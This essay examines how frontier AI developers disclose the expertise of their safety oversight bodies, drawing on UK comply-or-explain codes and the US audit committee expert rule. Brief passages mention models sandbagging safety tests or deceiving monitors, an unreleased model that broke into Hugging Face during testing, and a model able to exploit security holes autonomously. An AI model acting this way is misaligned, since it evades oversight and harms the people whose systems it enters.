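# Disclosure of expertise on frontier AI developers' safety oversight bodies

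## Safety oversight bodies and what it means to disclose their expertise

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since September 2023, such companies have been publishing policies promising to test their models for dangerous abilities and put protections in place. Many also promise to hold a model back if the protections fall short. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had such a policy by December 2025.

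These policies leave a good deal to judgement. Several developers have given at least part of the job of judging to a safety oversight body, meaning a board, board committee, trust or management group that oversees how the company handles serious AI risks. People outside the company rarely see such a body at work and usually cannot tell whether its members understand the technical material that engineers give them. One response is expertise disclosure, a public statement of which members have relevant knowledge and how they acquired it. Regulators have long asked listed companies for similar statements about the directors who oversee their accounts.

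### Three kinds of body

Safety oversight bodies differ in their legal position and in what they can make a company do.

A company's board of directors oversees risk, can replace senior executives, and may delegate some of its work to a committee of its own members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is one such committee. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and the committee, along with the full board, can delay a launch until the company has addressed its concerns. The SSC now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the committee can also require risk mitigation.

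An outside trust is further from daily business because its trustees choose some of the people who run the company but do not run it. When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), it described five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and over time a majority of the board. The trustees also receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The board still makes the decisions, so a trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to launch cannot directly stop it. Large enough supermajorities of stockholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

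A management group has the weakest legal position of the three, since its members work for the executives they advise. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, this group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal leaders. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members for one-year terms, picks the chair and makes all final decisions after hearing the group's recommendations. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". These rules may change, since OpenAI has now said that the framework no longer fits the systems it builds (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

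Among the other developers whose policies METR compiled, the Korean company Naver gives the final say to the board or its risk management committee, Microsoft to executive officers, and Cohere to its chief scientist. This matters for disclosure because management groups, boards and trusts need somewhat different knowledge. A member of a management group has to read the full technical reports. A director has to recognize when a briefing on those reports leaves something out, while a trustee mostly has to judge directors.

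### What these bodies have to judge

OpenAI has published its procedure in enough detail to follow step by step. Before a release, staff run automated tests to see whether the model may have reached a "capability threshold", a level of ability that could meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, for instance, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The Critical threshold covers a new kind of help, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat.

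The test results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well the protections against it work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose others. The chief executive decides whether to release the model. The SSC can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

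Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold through "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the test methods were. It has treated some models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule the possibility out. Its judgement of its Astra model changed after more tests. In August 2026 the company thought that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 1 September it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage.

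Decisions other than release are also at stake. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally, these documents would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. The SSC's remit is wider still. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the committee deals with not only existential dangers but "the entire swath of safety and security issues" around widely used AI systems.

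### The knowledge this draws on

At least five fields bear on these judgements:

- Machine learning. A test can understate what a model is able to do. Members need to know whether the testers used a version that seldom refuses requests, gave it good tools, and tried further training where an attacker could do the same.

- Alignment research, the study of how to make a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. A model may perform differently in a safety test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may deceive the people and programs that monitor it. Low scores then prove little.

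- Security. This covers both the model's skill at attacking computer systems and the company's ability to contain the model and protect it from thieves. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, as Constantin reported from its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do.

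- Biology. OpenAI's tests follow the making of a biological weapon through five stages, from first idea to release, and include troubleshooting in the laboratory. Someone with bench experience is better placed to say whether a model's answer would help a real novice.

- Risk management in other hazardous industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria that they adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk governance the median score was 20%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 75%. One explanation they offer is that governance, unlike the analysis of AI risks, has established precedents to borrow from.

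Hardly anyone is an expert in all five, so calling a member "an expert" means little unless the company says in what. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that even most members of an ethics board lack the very specific expertise needed to review a company's risk management. A body can get some of the expertise it lacks from outside. The SAG, for example, may ask outside specialists for an opinion, and OpenAI notes that they need not be AI experts. But someone on the body has to know enough to ask for the advice and use it.

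### Expertise without independence, authority, time or access

Besides expertise, an oversight body also needs independence, authority, time and access. Its members are independent if they have no employment, financial or family ties that could bias them in management's favour. The body has authority if it can make the company take an action or stop one. Members also need enough time to study the evidence, and they need to be able to see that evidence and question the staff who produced it.

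A safety committee can have expert members but lack independence, authority, time and unfiltered information. A hypothetical developer's board appoints a committee of four: a professor of machine learning, a virologist, a bank's former head of security and a retired nuclear inspector. All four are well qualified, but the company funds the professor's laboratory and employs the other three as consultants. The committee may only advise. It meets for two hours a quarter, and its papers are summaries by the team that wants to launch the model.

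Suppose critics complain, and the company replaces all four members of its safety committee with a retired judge, two charity directors and a former ambassador, none of whom has any tie to the company. The committee is now independent but knows much less. A veto over releases would give it authority, but its members would have no good way of telling when to use it. Paying them to work full time would not help much if they still had only the launch team's summaries to read. Full access to the company's systems would give them test logs that none of them could interpret. The company's own vice-presidents understand the logs, but giving them the veto would create a conflict of interest because their bonuses depend on the launch.

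Similar gaps occur in practice. When OpenAI first formed its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in 2024, the chief executive was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board; the company changed both later that year (OpenAI, 2024). Nine of the eleven members of the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting the board. Schuett and colleagues describe the Axon case and also note that many company directors work part-time and rely on management for information.

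Access varies a great deal. UNB reported that Kolter does not sit on the board of OpenAI's for-profit company but has "full observation rights" there, including access to its meetings and to all safety-related information. The outside specialists whom OpenAI brought in as "embedded assessors" in November 2026 got much less access, although they come from four AI safety and research organisations and so have relevant expertise. Only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

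### Four levels of disclosure

A company can disclose the expertise of an oversight body's members at four levels. It can name the members, publish their biographies, report the board's finding that a particular member is an expert, or provide evidence of what the body did.

An outsider who knows only the members' names can still look up their publications, check whether any of them work for the company, and notice if they all come from finance. None of this is possible without names. OpenAI explains in the *Preparedness Framework* how it appoints members of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) but does not name them.

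Biographies save outsiders from having to research members' backgrounds, and show which parts of a career the company thinks worth mentioning. They can be as short as those in OpenAI's 2024 announcement, which described each member of the SSC by a past or present job title, such as director of a university's machine learning department or general counsel of Sony. Someone who runs a machine learning department can surely follow an argument about training methods, but readers can't tell from the title whether that person has ever designed a test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic listed its first trustees' jobs and credited them as a group with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but did not say which trustees had expertise in which areas.

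A board discloses more when it names one of its members as an expert in a stated field, ideally under a published definition. Outsiders then know what the board concluded and what test it used, and they can object if the conclusion does not fit the member's biography. US securities rules have used this method for accounting expertise since 2003. The conclusion is still the company's opinion of its own people, though, and a loose definition makes it easy for a member to qualify.

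Evidence of what the body did would include how often it met, what it read, whom it questioned and which launches it delayed or changed. From this an outsider can learn whether the members used their knowledge. It is also the only level that reveals much about authority, time and access, because a delayed launch is a sign of authority and a record of meetings gives some idea of the hours. Companies disclose little of this evidence. OpenAI has stated that the SSC reviewed the launch criteria and test results for its o1 model, but not what the members asked or changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which leaves unclear whether the group reviewed any particular one. When an interviewer asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality, according to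 Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*. Some of this reticence is reasonable, since details of a weak safeguard could help an attacker.

### Comply or explain, disclose or explain, and a duty to have an expert

Under comply or explain, a company either follows each provision of a code of good practice or publicly explains why it doesn't. If a code recommended that every safety committee include an alignment researcher, a developer without one would have to say publicly why. The approach dates from a British code of 1992.

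Under a "disclose or explain" rule, a company must say whether it has a specified kind of expert and, if it doesn't, explain why. The rule does not recommend having one, at least on paper. The 2003 US rule on financial experts takes this form.

Under a duty to have an expert, a company without one breaks the rule, however good its reasons. Under the other two regimes, a company without an expert breaks the rule only if it fails to say so or to explain why. Any pressure to appoint one comes from having to publish that it has none, and from how investors, journalists or regulators react. That pressure is weak when a company can meet the disclosure rule with boilerplate, which is standard wording that tells the reader nothing specific to the company. A typical example is "the board believes its members collectively possess appropriate skills".

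## Comply or explain: the codes and their record since 1992

### The Cadbury Report

Comply or explain came out of a run of unexpected company failures in Britain. In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee on how boards report their finances and answer to shareholders. They worried that investors had little confidence in company accounts or auditors. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire kept the subject in the news while the committee worked. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992) published its findings that December in what is known as the Cadbury Report, after the committee's chairman, Adrian Cadbury.

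The report contained a short Code of Best Practice for boards. The committee recommended, for example, that companies have an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors (directors who do not also work as managers). None of this was compulsory, but the exchange planned to require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it complied with the code and give reasons where it did not. The requirement would apply to financial years ending after 30 June 1993. The exchange would enforce it like any other condition of listing, if necessary by publicly censuring the company.

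The committee considered a statutory code but thought a voluntary one would work better. A statute would set a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit. A voluntary code could instead describe the best existing practice, and pressure from shareholders would spread that practice faster. It also let companies that could not yet comply, such as smaller ones with few outside directors, explain why. The committee warned that legislation would probably follow if companies failed to support the code.

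The committee asked companies to disclose very little about expertise. It wrote that members of an audit committee need to understand the issues well enough to take an active part, and that audit committees should be able to invite outsiders with relevant experience. But it wanted companies to publish nothing about these members except their names.

### From a provision to a vote

The FRC now maintains the successor to Cadbury's code, the UK Corporate Governance Code, which was last revised in 2024. As the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) explains, companies must apply the code's broad principles and describe how they have done so, while comply or explain applies to the more detailed provisions. Both duties come from the listing rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the markets regulator, now writes instead of the exchange. These duties don't apply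 to large private companies, which have separate reporting rules.

Under one provision, at least one member of the audit committee should have recent and relevant financial experience. Suppose an engineering company's audit committee loses its only former finance director in October. An accountant who left practice fifteen years ago remains, but the board doubts that this experience counts as recent. In its next annual report, the board has to name the provision it departed from, state how long the departure lasted and explain why. It might write that the director left at short notice, that a retired audit partner is advising the committee for now, and that it expects to appoint a new member by June.

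Shareholders then judge whether the reason is good enough. An investor who finds it unconvincing can write to the chair, ask a question at the annual meeting, vote against re-electing the directors responsible, or sell the shares. If 20% or more of the votes go against the board's recommendation on any resolution, the code calls on the company, again on a comply-or-explain basis, to say how it will find out why and to publish an update within six months.

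Officials and auditors do much less in this chain than readers of an annual report might assume:

- The auditors review only part of the compliance statement. The Cadbury committee wanted them to cover the provisions where they could verify compliance objectively, and to speak up only if they found a departure that the company had not properly disclosed. The listing rules still confine their review to a handful of provisions, mostly on audit, risk and internal control.
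- The FCA can censure or fine a company that breaks the listing rules, for instance by publishing no statement at all. It does not grade the reasons.
- The FRC reads the annual reports of about 100 companies each year and publishes what it finds. It often reprints good passages under the company's name and paraphrases weak ones without it. It cannot reject an explanation.

A company must make the statement, but anything further depends on its shareholders. The Cadbury committee recognised this and looked in particular to pension funds, insurers and other institutions, which by 1992 owned most shares in quoted companies. These investors had votes and could get meetings with boards. They had less reason to read explanations closely, because an investor who persuades a company to improve does all the work but shares the benefit with every other shareholder.

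### Expertise in the British and German codes

The provision on financial experience entered the British code in 2003, the same year that the US rule on audit committee financial experts took effect. Under the current version, the board "should satisfy itself" that one member of the audit committee has "recent and relevant" financial experience, and the committee as a whole should have competence relevant to the company's sector. The code doesn't define "recent and relevant". A finance director who retired last year surely qualifies, but the board decides whether a former chief executive who once supervised a finance department does. The board also doesn't have to name the member with this experience, although many companies do.

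Even companies acting in good faith may disclose little about expertise, because comply or explain produces explanations only of departures from a code. The Cadbury committee stated that boards need not comment on each item they comply with. A company without a financial expert therefore has to explain why, but a company with one can report full compliance in a sentence, without telling shareholders who the expert is or how that person acquired the knowledge.

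Another provision avoids the problem because following it means publishing something. All directors stand for re-election every year, and the board should give shareholders, with the voting papers, the specific reasons why each director's contribution is important to the company's long-term success. Shareholders therefore have this information when they vote. But the reasons concern a director's overall contribution, so a board can praise someone's commercial judgement and long service without mentioning whether they could follow an argument about computer security.

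The FCA's disclosure rules require the audit committees of most listed companies to include at least one member competent in accounting or auditing. The engineering company in the example could therefore explain the lack of recent experience, but it still needed the accountant on its committee.

Since 2002, German law has required listed companies to explain departures from the German Corporate Governance Code, which a government-appointed commission writes. Under section 161 of the Stock Corporation Act, a company's management board and the supervisory board that appoints and monitors it must declare every year whether the company has followed the code's recommendations and is following them now. If it is not following one, they must say which and why. The declaration must stay on the company's website. The recommendations themselves remain voluntary, as in Britain.

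The German code goes further than the British one on disclosing expertise. The 2022 version recommends that the supervisory board draw up a profile of the skills it needs, including knowledge of the sustainability issues that matter to the business. The board should then publish how far it meets the profile in a qualification matrix, a table showing which director has which skills. By law, the supervisory board of a listed company must include at least one member with expertise in accounting and at least one other with expertise in auditing. The code recommends that the company name the audit committee members who have this expertise and give details of it. A company that does not do so must explain why.

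A matrix can still be uninformative. Supervisory board members commonly rate themselves, and companies choose their own column headings and their own standard for a tick. A tick under "digitalisation" might mean a career in software engineering or a two-day course. Outsiders can see from the matrix which members are credited with a skill, which a bare statement of compliance doesn't show, but they still need a biography to know what the tick means.

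German enforcement differs too. Auditors check only that the declaration exists, not whether it is accurate, but shareholders can sue over a false one. In a 2009 case about Deutsche Bank, the Federal Court of Justice held that an incorrect declaration on a significant point can invalidate the annual resolution in which shareholders approve the boards' conduct. This sanction does not apply to declarations that are true but uninformative.

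### What companies wrote

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial British companies from 1998 to 2004. They found that compliance kept rising and that companies which departed from the code often used standard explanations. Their earlier working paper, Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), gives the details. They took companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest firms on the London exchange, and checked every annual report they could find against eight provisions of the Combined Code, the successor to Cadbury's. Companies complied in 84.7% of the 10,288 checks, with the rate rising from 76.7% in 1998 to 91.4% in 2004.

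They then sorted the departures by the explanation the company gave. In 17% of cases there was none, which breaks the listing rule as well as the spirit of the code. They counted an explanation as specific if it mentioned verifiable circumstances of the company, and as general otherwise. Roughly six in ten departures had a general explanation and two in ten had a specific one. Companies gave specific reasons in more than 40% of cases where they had not appointed a senior independent director, but in only 14% of departures from the provision on nomination committees.

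Two companies departed from the same provision, but only one gave specific reasons. The code favoured notice periods of a year or less for executive directors, because longer periods mean larger payoffs for dismissed directors. In 1998 the services company Rentokil Initial had longer contracts, which its board believed were "in the best interests of the company", a reason any company could give for any departure. In 2002 the drug maker GlaxoSmithKline had to give its executives 24 months' notice. It set out the terms, including clauses that restricted executives from joining competitors or disclosing secrets, and argued that shorter contracts would weaken both the protection of its intellectual property and its pay offer in a global market. It also said it had considered guidance from the associations of British insurers and pension funds.

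GlaxoSmithKline's explanation was specific enough to check and dispute. A shareholder could compare the notice period with those at rival drug companies, or ask why the restrictions couldn't go into a one-year contract. Shareholders did dispute it in May 2003, when they narrowly rejected the company's pay report in an advisory vote, largely over what the chief executive would receive on dismissal. The company later moved to one-year contracts. An explanation can therefore be informative without being persuasive. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons were sound, and they note that this makes their count of good explanations optimistic.

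Comply or explain had a similar record in the rest of Europe. A 2006 directive requires listed companies across the European Union to refer to a governance code and report on it by comply or explain, according to the European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011). The Commission had hired the advisory firm RiskMetrics to find out how well such reporting worked. The firm's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance in the Member States* (2009) examined 270 listed companies in 18 countries and surveyed business associations, director institutes and shareholders. Regulators and institutional shareholders widely supported comply or explain, the blog Corporate Law and Governance reported in *Europe* (2009). But the European Commission concluded that most explanations were not informative enough and that in many countries nobody monitored the codes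 sufficiently.

More recent British figures come from the FRC's yearly samples of 100 companies. In the 2022 review, 73 companies disclosed a departure from at least one provision. The number fell to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributed that year's drop mainly to a single provision, on bringing executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. Old contracts had kept many companies from complying, and these were running out. The number rose to 39 in the latest review, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, how long the chair had served, and the yearly review of the board's performance.

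Companies have become better at disclosing departures from the code, but their explanations have improved less. Nearly all of those that departed from it in the latest sample identified the provision, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), a London law firm's summary of the review. In 2023 the FRC found boilerplate and some departures with no explanation, as FM magazine's *UK FRC* reported. In 2024 explanations were often "vague and lacked a clear rationale", in a passage that the shareholder-voting adviser ISS quotes in *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting*. In 2026 the FRC still called their quality inconsistent.

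The compliance figures may also overstate how many companies comply. The FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026) reports that several companies had claimed full compliance when they had departed from a provision. Under this guidance, a good explanation gives the background, a convincing reason for the alternative, the risks and what the company is doing about them, and when it intends to comply, all in language a reader can understand. The FRC contrasts this with what companies wrote about chairs who were not independent. One stated only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

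The guidance also contains an explanation that discloses expertise. The code recommends that the chair of the committee on executive pay should have served on such a committee for at least a year before being appointed. When the engine maker Rolls-Royce appointed Irene Dorner to that post in January 2020, she had been on the committee for five months. In the explanation, as the FRC reproduces it, the company gave the date she joined and the number of meetings she had attended, and described how her four years on the audit committee had taught her about the financial targets used in setting pay. It also cited her two years running human resources for a unionised workforce of 55,000 at the bank HSBC. The company stated how she had acquired her knowledge and how it was useful, and an outsider could verify much of this. Rolls-Royce had to write the explanation because Dorner fell short of the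 provision, and would not have needed one for a chair with thirteen months' service and no other relevant experience.

Companies also volunteer information about expertise. Macfarlanes noted that 83% of companies in the 2026 sample mentioned the cybersecurity expertise their board had access to. But "access" can mean an employee or a consultant, so the figure does not show how many boards had a director who could question what the expert told them. Companies' reporting was weaker still on what their boards had done with such expertise. The FRC found that many reports described what the board had reviewed, discussed or decided, but not what had changed as a result.

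### The case for flexibility

Defenders of comply or explain can accept most of this record and still prefer the approach to binding rules. Companies differ, and a structure that suits a bank may not suit a young firm whose founder knows the product better than anyone. A rigid rule would make the founder give up the chair, but under comply or explain the founder can remain as chair if the board explains why and describes the checks it has put in place. The FRC regards a good explanation as evidence of better governance than "tick box compliance", and wants investors and their advisers to stop treating departures from the code as failures. Smaller companies, which the Cadbury committee had in mind when it allowed for exceptions, used the flexibility slightly more than others in the 2026 sample.

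Regulators still choose comply or explain for new subjects. In 2026 the FCA proposed making part of its new sustainability reporting compulsory for listed companies, but after consulting them and others it chose comply or explain for all of it, as Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reported.

If the defenders are right, companies that depart from a code for good reasons should do at least as well as those that comply, and companies that depart without a good reason should do worse. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues tested this by comparing the share returns of two portfolios. One held companies that either complied fully or gave specific explanations for departing, and the other held companies that departed with a general explanation or none. The first earned about 5% a year more on average. When Arcot and Bruno adjusted for company size and for share price relative to accounting value in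 a companion paper, the gap grew to more than 12% a year. Companies that departed from the code and gave specific explanations earned about as much as companies that complied. Arcot and Bruno later reported in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) that companies departing for genuine reasons outperformed the rest.

These results fit the defenders' case, but they don't show that letting companies depart from the code made them perform better. A well-run company probably writes better annual reports and also earns more, so its explanation may only be a sign of good management. Twelve per cent a year is a suspiciously large gap, and the calculation did not allow for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising for a time. The sample included only companies in the FTSE 350 at the end of 2003, so it left out any that had failed or shrunk out of the index before then, including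 any whose unusual structures had gone badly wrong.

Companies' behavior over time fits the defenders' account less well. If boards were adjusting their structures to changing circumstances, some should have moved away from the code as their needs changed, and explained why. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company in the sample that stopped complying and gave a specific reason that was not temporary. Most companies that departed from the code repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance. The economists inferred that investors were pressing for compliance and paying little attention to reasons. They interpreted the return gap the same way, since investors who noticed the difference between good and bad explanations would have traded on it until the gap shrank.

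The supermarket chain Morrisons is their main example of how late shareholder pressure can come. It had no non-executive directors and departed from six of the eight provisions, with poor explanations or none. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. Then in 2004 Morrisons bought a rival, Safeway, and issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Over the following year its shares fell nearly 40% behind the FTSE 100 index of the biggest companies. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and several more by September. The explanations had given investors no way to tell whether the board could handle a large takeover, and investors asked for outside directors only after the takeover had gone wrong. One could still say that the family-run board had served the company well for a century, and that the code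 is flexible to allow for such boards.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues proposed making provisions compulsory where companies made little good use of the freedom to depart from them. For each provision, they compared the number of specific explanations with the number of unexplained departures. Unexplained departures were more common for the provisions on how many directors should be non-executive, how many of those should be independent, and who should sit on the pay committee. The researchers thought little would be lost by making the first two compulsory, because nearly every company already met them. For the provision on who should sit on the audit committee, specific explanations clearly outnumbered unexplained departures, which suggests that some companies had difficulty finding the right members. The FRC found something similar in 2025, when nine of the 100 companies in its sample departed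 from the audit committee provision, most of them temporarily and because directors had left or changed roles.

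## The US rule on audit committee financial experts, 2002 to 2009

### Why Congress wrote section 407

The American rule on expertise, like the Cadbury code, followed a run of corporate scandals, but it began with legislation. The energy company Enron, then the seventh largest listed company in the United States, went bankrupt in December 2001 after moving billions of dollars of assets and debts off its books. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom disclosed that it had treated $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. It filed for bankruptcy a month later, and the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee noted that this surpassed Enron's as the largest corporate bankruptcy. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. The Congressional Research Service (2002) described it as a response to the accounting scandals and to the many companies that had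 revised their published accounts.

Section 407 of the act, on the expertise of audit committees, was a response more to Enron than to WorldCom. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs approved the bill on 18 June, a week before WorldCom's disclosure, and the full Senate passed it 97 to 0 after the disclosure. In *Public Company Accounting Reform and Investor Protection Act of 2002* (2002), the Senate committee gave two reasons for the provision: an audit committee's effectiveness depends partly on what its members know about auditing and finance, and investors may want to know whether at least one member has "relevant, sophisticated financial expertise".

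Enron fits this reasoning poorly. The chairman of its audit committee, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and former dean of Stanford's business school, and another member also had accounting training and professional experience. In *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that only one of the six members seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting. Enron could almost certainly have named a financial expert in its annual report. Yet when the committee learned in February 1999 that the company's accounting practices "push limits", the board let them continue. The subcommittee found that some directors had financial ties to Enron and that the board did not routinely meet without management. Committee meetings generally lasted an hour or two. The subcommittee still recommended that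 the chair of every listed company's audit committee have financial or accounting expertise.

Section 407, as it stands in the U.S. Code, directs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to make companies disclose whether their audit committee has at least one financial expert, "and if not, the reasons therefor". This disclose-or-explain rule lets a company go without an expert if it gives its reasons. The New York Stock Exchange already had a rule that sounded stricter. Since 1999 it had required audit committees to include someone with accounting or financial management expertise, but it let each board decide what that meant and did not require the board to name the person.

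Congress left the definition of a financial expert to the SEC. It told the agency to consider whether a person understands accounting principles and the work of an audit committee, has prepared or audited the accounts of comparable companies, has applied accounting principles to estimates, and has worked with internal accounting controls. The agency had 180 days to issue final rules.

### The five attributes and the board's decision

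The SEC published its rule in January 2003. Most companies had to comply in annual reports for financial years ending on or after 15 July 2003, and small ones five months later. In its adopting release, the SEC (2003) explained that it had lengthened the term to "audit committee financial expert" because its definition was about accounting, while finance also covers subjects such as raising capital and valuing companies. An audit committee financial expert must have all five of these attributes:

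1. An understanding of financial statements and of generally accepted accounting principles, the standard rules for preparing company accounts.
2. The ability to assess how those principles apply, in general, to estimates, accruals and reserves. These are the figures that depend most on judgement, such as the money a manufacturer sets aside for future warranty claims.
3. Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating financial statements, or actively supervising people who do. The accounting issues in those statements must be about as broad and complex as the ones the company can reasonably expect in its own.
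4. An understanding of internal controls and procedures for financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts.
5. An understanding of what an audit committee does.

The rule also lists acceptable ways of acquiring these attributes. The person may have worked as an auditor, public accountant, controller, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer, or in a similar job. Actively supervising someone in one of those jobs also counts. So does overseeing or assessing how companies or accountants prepare, audit or evaluate accounts, which would cover a former bank regulator. The last route is "other relevant experience". The SEC added that the expertise should come from experience and not merely from education.

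The full board then has to decide whether the committee has such a person. It cannot just publish every member's qualifications and let readers judge. Neither a career as an auditor nor past service on an audit committee automatically qualifies someone. The SEC also expected the board to consider the person's integrity, including any disciplinary record.

If the board finds an expert, the annual report must name that person and state whether they are independent of management, as the stock exchanges define independence. The company may name further experts but need not look for them. Some commenters thought the independence statement unnecessary, because another section of the act would require every audit committee member of a listed company to be independent. The SEC kept the requirement because only 7,250 of the roughly 17,000 companies that reported to it were listed.

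If the board finds no expert on the audit committee, the company must disclose that and explain why. The rule sets no standard for the explanation, so a small company could write that it had not found a suitable candidate. It could also describe which attributes the committee's members have between them, but not count them collectively as one expert, because the SEC took the statute's phrase "at least 1 member" to mean an individual.

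The disclosure takes up very little space in an annual report. The SEC estimated that its new disclosures on experts and on codes of ethics would together take a company about 2.1 hours of work a year and cost it $206 in outside legal help.

### How the definition widened

The definition that the SEC (2002) had proposed the previous October was much narrower, as the adopting release shows.

| | Proposal, October 2002 | Final rule, January 2003 |
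|---|---|---|
| Estimates, accruals and reserves | Experience applying accounting principles to items comparable to the company's own | Ability to assess how the principles apply in general |
| Financial statements | Experience preparing or auditing them | Experience preparing, auditing, analysing or evaluating them, or actively supervising people who do |
| Internal controls | Experience | Understanding |
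| How the person gained the expertise | As an accountant, auditor or senior finance officer, or in a job that in the board's judgement gave similar expertise | Also by supervising such people, by overseeing companies or accountants, or through other relevant experience |
| Where the person gained it | For finance officers, at a company that reported to the SEC | At any company, including private and foreign ones |
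| What the company discloses | The number and names of all its experts, and the board's reasons if it judged someone's expertise to be "similar" | The name of at least one expert, and a brief list of the person's experience if it counts as "other relevant experience" |

The SEC received more than 200 letters about this and two related proposals, and the definition drew the most comments. Investors generally supported the agency's approach, and some wanted more disclosure. But most commenters on the definition found it too restrictive. Several doubted that small companies could recruit anyone who met it. Some companies said they already had exemplary audit committees with no member who would qualify. Others pointed to industries such as insurance, where reserve accounting is so specialised that a company might have to recruit someone with ties to a competitor. The release also cites a Fortune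 article with a headline complaint that Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, would not qualify.

The SEC gave way on most of this but kept all five attributes. Some commenters had argued that Congress told the SEC only to "consider" the items in the statute, and that it could let each board decide what "expert" meant. The agency answered that this approach would be highly subjective and might amount to abandoning its duty under section 407. It accepted that some companies would have to find a new director before they could report having an expert.

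The proposed rule would normally have required an expert to have prepared or audited accounts, but the final rule required only the ability to judge them. This arguably suits the job better, since audit committee members question the accounts rather than prepare them. The SEC noted that professional analysts, investment bankers and venture capitalists read financial statements with suspicion and would be well prepared to press management and the auditors. But the same title now covered a retired audit partner, a stock analyst and a former chief executive, who would notice quite different things in the same accounts.

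The wider definition also made reporting an expert less informative, because when nearly every company can name one, doing so no longer distinguishes a strong committee from an average one. The SEC widened the definition partly so that more companies could report having an expert, since commenters feared that investors would react badly to companies that reported having none. Researchers have since tested whether investors value accountants more than other designated experts.

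### A former chief executive as expert

Suppose a maker of medical scanners is considering whether a member of its audit committee qualifies as a financial expert. She was chief executive of an industrial pump company for nine years. She has never worked as an accountant, but its chief financial officer reported to her throughout.

The SEC explained that "active supervision" requires more than a reporting line. Supervisors must take part in resolving the same general kinds of accounting issues as the people they supervise, and must have gained general expertise at least comparable to theirs through experience. A chief executive who mostly ran operations and signed what the finance department produced would not qualify.

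The board therefore asks what she did. Every quarter she reviewed the warranty reserve with the chief financial officer, and she once made him raise it because a new pump was failing early. They worked out when to record revenue from multiyear service contracts. When the auditors found that a subsidiary had been miscounting its stock, she took charge of redesigning the checks. She also attended her own company's audit committee meetings and answered the members' questions.

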